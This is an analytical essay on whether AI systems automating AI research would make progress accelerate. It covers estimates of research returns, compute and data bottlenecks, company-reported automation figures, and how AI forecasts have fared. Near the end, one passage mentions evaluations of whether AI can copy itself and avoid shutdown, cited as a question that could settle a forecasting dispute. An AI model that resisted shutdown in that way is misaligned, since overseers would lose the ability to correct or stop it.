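If AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate as long as r, the returns to research effort, stayed above 1 and nothing else held back the research. Nobody can observe that situation yet, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the work and the supply of chips grew fast. They then ask what else might prevent acceleration. AI companies also publish figures on how much of the work their systems already do.

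### Estimates of the returns to research

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, language modelling and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). They measured research effort by the number of papers in each field, and results by existing estimates of how quickly better software had reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

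The central estimates of r for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Doubling the research makes software 2.3 times as efficient if r is 1.2, and 3.7 times as efficient if r is 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% credible interval (the range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the model and data) from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

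The intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume it was constant. Paper counts also miss ideas that cross between fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers excludes that work.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r with a method that doesn't depend on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort, as its share of spending suggests, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort gives an r of about 0.96.

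The most recent estimate, by Tadepalli, is close to this. It puts efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, in a model where acceleration requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1. All three calculations draw on much the same literature about software progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. Their values are also so close to the threshold that a small error in either growth rate would change whether the condition is met.

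Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Software improved while companies were buying far more chips, and some of the improvements, such as the Transformer, bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the historical record suggests. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

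### How a tenfold pace could follow

To see how fast progress might become, Chan and colleagues average the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. With these values, every doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They start from an estimate that software now doubles its training efficiency every 4.5 months. The growth rate passes ten times its starting value within nine doublings, which take

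4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 17 months begin when AI systems have taken over all of the research, and the figure is based on r staying the same and nothing else slowing progress.

The result depends heavily on λ, which the data determine poorly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number. With the same ratio, the tenfold pace takes about 23 months to arrive if λ is 1, and about 32 months if λ is 0.7.

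The result also depends on the starting speed. Doubling every 4.5 months means improving more than sixfold a year, while other estimates are closer to threefold. At threefold, the 17 months become 29, and if λ is also 0.7, they become about four and a half years. In that slower case, software would have to improve more than 100,000-fold before progress was ten times as fast, compared with about 500-fold in the original calculation. It is much harder to believe that r would stay above 1 through that much improvement.

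### Experiments need chips

Full automation would make research labour abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and that doing a day of an AI researcher's work takes about 500,000. OpenAI could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert AI systems cost no more to run than today's. But the automated researchers would have to share the company's existing chips to test their ideas.

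*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that whether progress accelerates depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, the condition for acceleration is still r > 1. If they can't, additional researchers eventually add almost nothing. Progress would then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as technology improved, and in that case human researchers could set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

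In an intermediate case, additional labour always helps but counts only in proportion to its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about one third, which lowers their estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold.

To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. They measured the response with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of computing power to staff rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. A value above 1 means thinking can replace experiments well enough for the loop to continue.

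Their first estimate was 2.58, far above the threshold. They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

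Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training its models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant ratio also implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

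The dispute depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports research suggesting that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might learn to do so better. More efficient software wouldn't settle the matter, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for frontier models in the same proportion. If experiments have to grow with frontier models, a company can run no more of them than before.

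A real bottleneck may still allow a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, slightly below the threshold. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. Progress could not accelerate forever, but a year of it would fit into about 12 days. At an elasticity near zero, there would be hardly any speed-up.

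Training data could run short in the same way. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can now make their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. This is partly possible in AI research too, since an AI system can change a training program and measure whether it runs better. In biology, checking an answer may require laboratory work.

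### The slowest task

According to the weak-link argument, the steps AI can't speed up limit how fast research can go. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: five to write the code, three to run the experiments and two for people to decide what to try next.

| What changes | Weeks for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| AI writes code 10 times as fast | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| AI writes code 100 times as fast | 5.05 | 2.0 |
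| AI writes code and makes decisions 10 times as fast | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| The same, and experiments take half as long | 2.2 | 4.5 |

Raising the speedup in coding from ten times to a hundred times saves less than half a week. The larger gains come from speeding up the other steps. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

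The answer to the weak-link argument is that the share of research work that only people can do can keep shrinking. If that share halves every year, the maximum speed of research doubles every year, so progress can keep accelerating even if people always remain part of the process.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. In their simple simulation, where AI systems do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Besides the software loop, they model how better technology in one field helps research in others and how higher output pays for more research.

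The answer depends mostly on whether the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest. Tadepalli estimates the rate of shrinkage indirectly, by combining growth in time horizons (the length of task that AI systems can complete) with the distribution of task lengths in a set of software and research tasks. His estimate of capability returns is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

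This suggests that automation is spreading fast enough, provided that longer tasks are harder for AI. Time horizons provide little information about short tasks that remain difficult, such as choosing a promising research question. Tadepalli also has to assume that very long tasks follow a regular statistical pattern, because nobody has tested AI systems on enough of them.

When he varied all the inputs within their uncertainty, an explosion followed in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of them. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% figure doesn't account for any shortage of computing power for training or experiments, so it is too high if such a shortage exists.

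### Work that takes time

More researchers help only if they can divide the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in the usual growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a trillion of them. That can't be right, since some problems have to be solved in order. The article still forecasts that automated research will lead to a technological explosion, but probably a later one than the usual models imply.

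Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. At a tenfold pace, a year of today's progress would take about five weeks, so the field would make about two and a half years of today's progress during a single three-month run. To sustain that pace, developers would have to make their training runs much shorter or get most of their gains in some other way.

Both are possible to some degree. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that more efficient software can make experiments and training runs steadily shorter. Chan and colleagues note that developers can also keep improving a model after its initial training. But a developer who makes training twice as efficient has to trade off finishing the same model in half the time against training a much better one in the same time. Competition has so far given companies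 good reason to prefer the better model.

In Ord's analysis, the shortest possible round of improvement determines how long an acceleration can last. Nobody has measured how short a round can get, so there is less evidence about time than about returns or computing power.

### What companies report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have published most of the figures on how far automation has gone. The table lists the figures that Chan and colleagues or Cunningham and colleagues cite, plus one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

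| Measure | Figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research and development work at Anthropic that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
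| Researchers' own estimate of their productivity gain at Anthropic | About fourfold in spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times in early 2026 | METR |

Only the last row comes from outside the companies, and it too relies on people judging their own productivity. Such judgments can be wrong even about whether AI tools help or hurt. In 2025 METR measured how fast experienced programmers worked with and without AI tools, and found that the tools slowed them down, although the programmers believed they had worked faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people's confidence in their own estimates is no more reliable than it was.

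Companies gain from appearing to be ahead, and the automation they measure can exceed the progress it produces. Lines of code, for example, are easy to count, and AI systems tend to write many of them. The 26% figure is more relevant, but even if it is correct, the effect so far could be modest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at the old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

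The rise from 1% to 26% in about five months is more striking than the level. But the share can't keep multiplying like this, because it can't exceed 100%, and the last tasks may be the hardest. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, OpenAI's latest model family, still fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Several of Chan's co-authors work at AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which gives them better access to what happens there and a stake in how people see it.

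### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues test the present loop directly. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. To sustain itself, the loop must double research effort each time efficiency doubles.
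2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. Each point must therefore add about 15% to research effort, since four or five gains of that size double it.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. If Anthropic's staff are right about their fourfold gain, the gain per point is about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the gain per point is probably lower. They conclude that the feedback loops "are not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

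The first step is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly software progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The next table shows what each estimate would imply if the rest of their calculation stayed the same.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
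| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The observed 9% is below the threshold in every row except the last. The rows aren't fully comparable, because some cover only a model's initial training and others cover the whole process of building it. Still, someone who accepts both the tenfold estimate and the staff's fourfold gain should conclude that the loop is already strong enough. I would take this more as a reason for caution about the calculation than as evidence of an explosion, because the tenfold estimate is the highest one and the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate.

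An average of 9% is also consistent with a faster recent gain. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish what they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI for research. Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution is still below the threshold and probably approaching it, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement isn't a second measurement.

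AI could make researchers much more productive while progress stays steady, because AI companies were already expanding so fast and the problems have become harder. If research effort must triple every year to keep software improving at a constant rate, a fourfold productivity gain from AI equals about 15 months of the usual expansion.

Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. By one measure, though, it has accelerated. The time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. But companies greatly increased their spending over those years and introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Either could have caused the faster doubling without any help from AI systems doing research.

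### From faster AI to a faster economy

Faster AI research would not automatically make the economy grow faster, and many economists doubt this second step. Someone who forecasts 3.5% growth even with very capable AI may not dispute any estimate of r.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. These figures may understate AI's economic value, since people who use chatbots would want far more money to give them up than AI companies earn from them.

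The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. The effect can therefore be very different for software and for cancer treatments, because a new algorithm can be used as soon as it works, while a new drug needs clinical trials. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technological progress much if experiments, supply chains and regulation caused the same delays as they do now.

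Politics can also slow the step. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

These obstacles matter most while people and existing institutions still do much of the work. The economy-wide models that predict explosive growth assume that machines can replace workers almost everywhere. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating production would then have a dramatic effect on growth even without faster research. The AI in these models is much more capable than a system that excels at improving software, because it can also run factories, care for patients and repair roads.

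Acceleration could also come through hardware, though more slowly. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for AI designing better chips, and 80% for AI expanding chip production. These figures are judgments, but their order makes sense because making more chips would relieve the shortage of computing power that could stop the software loop. Building the chip factories would take years, so an acceleration that began in software might stall and then resume once they were running.

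## How forecasts made on each view have turned out

People who doubt rapid AI progress and people who expect it have both made forecasts that can now be checked. Most of these forecasts cover one to three years and concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that developers use to test AI systems. They are good evidence of who judged recent progress better, but much weaker evidence of whether progress will accelerate.

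### When AI beat the forecasts

Forecasters badly underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt held a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best AI scores on two benchmarks a year later. They expected AI to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, which come from contests for the best high school students, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model solved 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the best model scored 68%. Ajeya Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did.

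In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

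| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results were driven by better language models, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. Still, both groups underestimated progress, and the group that knew less about AI underestimated it more.

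Forecasters who expected faster change weren't always more accurate, however. Climate experts also expected more from the technology in their field than superforecasters did, and they were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate.

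Newer forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

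But as a reader points out in a comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The previous four best models had each solved one problem, and three different ones in total. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about 5% of the time by luck. The forecast was for the best score among many models, which makes a lucky result more likely. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but by less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

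In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two more than seven months before the end of the year.

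Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months would mean doubling every seven months, which matches the older pace of progress in time horizons, not the faster pace since 2024. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the two medians together imply a sharp slowdown rather than merely a lack of acceleration, with the doubling time lengthening to well over two years.

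### Forecasts that were close or too early

People who expect advanced AI soon made fairly accurate forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
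| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

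The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the trend in past scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because those scores might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

The FrontierMath forecasts look more accurate than they were because their errors partly cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% below the final score, and later ones were about 10% above it.

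Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, but flaws in the benchmark may partly explain why. OpenAI's 2026 audit found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it checked, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model could therefore lose points for correct solutions.

AI researchers' older forecasts look accurate in one survey and inaccurate in the next. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey as of 2023. Six had come sooner than the median forecast and six later. Progress was mostly faster than expected in language and programming and slower in games and robotics.

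The respondents did much worse when AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, a few months before the launch of ChatGPT. By Alexander's count in 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the respondents expected. None could yet have come later, because the earliest of the new median dates was 2024. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, about three milestones in 32 would have come that early. Their median date for winning at poker was 2027, though a program had already done it in 2019.

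Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable, such as six years for a task of medium difficulty. Someone who always says "six years" is right about a 2022 breakthrough if asked in 2016, but wrong if asked in 2022. If everyone did this, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys, whereas they wouldn't have moved at all if everyone had kept to a fixed date. The median shift was three years, so the good results of 2016 may be partly due to luck.

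Some people who expect fast progress have predicted it too early. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then surges. When the group compared the scenario with events, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it later put the figure nearer 75%. Developments that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years at the first rate and about two years and eight months at the second. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group has since moved its own forecast dates slightly earlier. These comparisons cover only the period before the predicted surge, so they show that the timetable was too fast but not whether the surge will happen.

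Forecast dates on the site Metaculus have moved both earlier and later. Alexander reports that the forecast for "weakly general" AI, which must pass a university entrance test and play video games, among other things, started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason before falling again in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the October 2022 forecast as 2028. In July 2026, the forecast was still August 2028. If forecasters had kept expecting the same wait as in October 2022, the date would have moved to about 2032.

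### Why these records don't test acceleration

Most of the resolved forecasts cover periods over which people who expect acceleration and people who doubt it have little reason to disagree. For example, suppose a measure of AI now doubles every four months. One forecaster expects that pace to continue, and another expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. After one year, the first predicts an eightfold rise and the second about a tenfold rise. After two years, they predict 64-fold and about 415-fold rises.

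Benchmarks narrow the gap further because scores can't exceed 100%. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. People can agree about the scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They differ crucially on how closely benchmark scores track progress towards such AI.

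A good record on short forecasts mostly shows skill at extending trends, which a simple formula can also do. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. This result supports starting a forecast from a steady trend, but it doesn't show that trends will always continue.

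Revenue broke its trend in 2025, growing 4.8-fold. Many AI Digest respondents had assumed that it would double or triple each year. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Believers in rapid AI progress made this mistake, so they too can underestimate a change in the growth rate. But revenue also depends on prices and customers, so its faster growth isn't a measurement of faster technological progress.

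The tournament included one question directly about extreme acceleration, on whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Hadshar reports a median probability of 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts. The question will stay open until 2100 unless such a year occurs first.

The answers were also unstable. In a later survey, superforecasters gave it a 3% chance of happening by 2100 but a 3.8% chance of happening by 2070. The two figures can't reflect one consistent set of beliefs, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

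### A test that could show acceleration

A better test would compare growth rates in successive periods, fixed in advance, on a scale without a ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes close to allowing this. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. If each point represents the same proportional improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their test of the feedback loop, the growth rate itself rose.

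Progress has been steady since then, at about 14 points a year over the two years to September 2026, according to Epoch's data. Someone who expected the acceleration to continue should have predicted more than 15 points a year, and someone who dismissed the speed-up as a blip should have predicted a return to about eight, so both would have been wrong.

We would expect larger budgets and reasoning models to raise the pace of progress once and then leave it steady. They could also explain the faster doubling of time horizons. A feedback loop strong enough to accelerate progress should raise the pace repeatedly. A rise in the best score of 20 points in one year and 27 in the next, without a matching jump in spending, would be good evidence for such a loop. Another two years at 14 points a year would count against the view that the loop is already strong enough, but not against the view that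 it could become so once AI does nearly all the research.

### Whether argument changes minds

The 2022 tournament also tested whether participants could persuade each other. Over four months, they discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for good explanations. According to Longterm Wiki, domain experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and superforecasters put it at 9%, with the widest disagreement over AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

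In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side persuaded the other much. They find this puzzling if people weigh all the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that supports their view, especially when they can't soon be proved wrong. Participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were.

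Discussion brought superforecasters closer to agreement. Hadshar reports that the spread of their dates for an "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour test of conversation and several other challenges, shrank by 38%. The spread of the domain experts' dates grew by 35%, but only nine of them answered. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

According to comments below the post on Planned Obsolescence, experts at first forecast a much higher cost than superforecasters did for the most expensive AI training run in 2030. The experts lowered their forecasts after discussion, and the two groups ended at $100 million to $180 million. Cotra thought both groups' forecasts were far too low and expected one run to cost over $1 billion by 2025. If she was right, the discussion made the experts less accurate.

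The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group and more direct contact. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in which 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI did background reading and talked online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

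| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Argument does not explain all of this change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

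Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The groups also gave similar odds that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. But the median year they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned.

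The sceptics assumed at the outset that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theory. Economists similarly grant that AI may become very capable but expect only modest economic growth to follow.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would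 change their minds.

People in other fields don't give up their theories easily either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had worked with an intellectual opponent said that beliefs had changed, and 24% said they hadn't. Another 41% gave more complicated answers, often describing a better understanding of when each theory holds.

New evidence about AI seems to change minds, though slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and finds that every group has moved its expected date for AGI closer in recent years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'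 from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months, without an organized debate.
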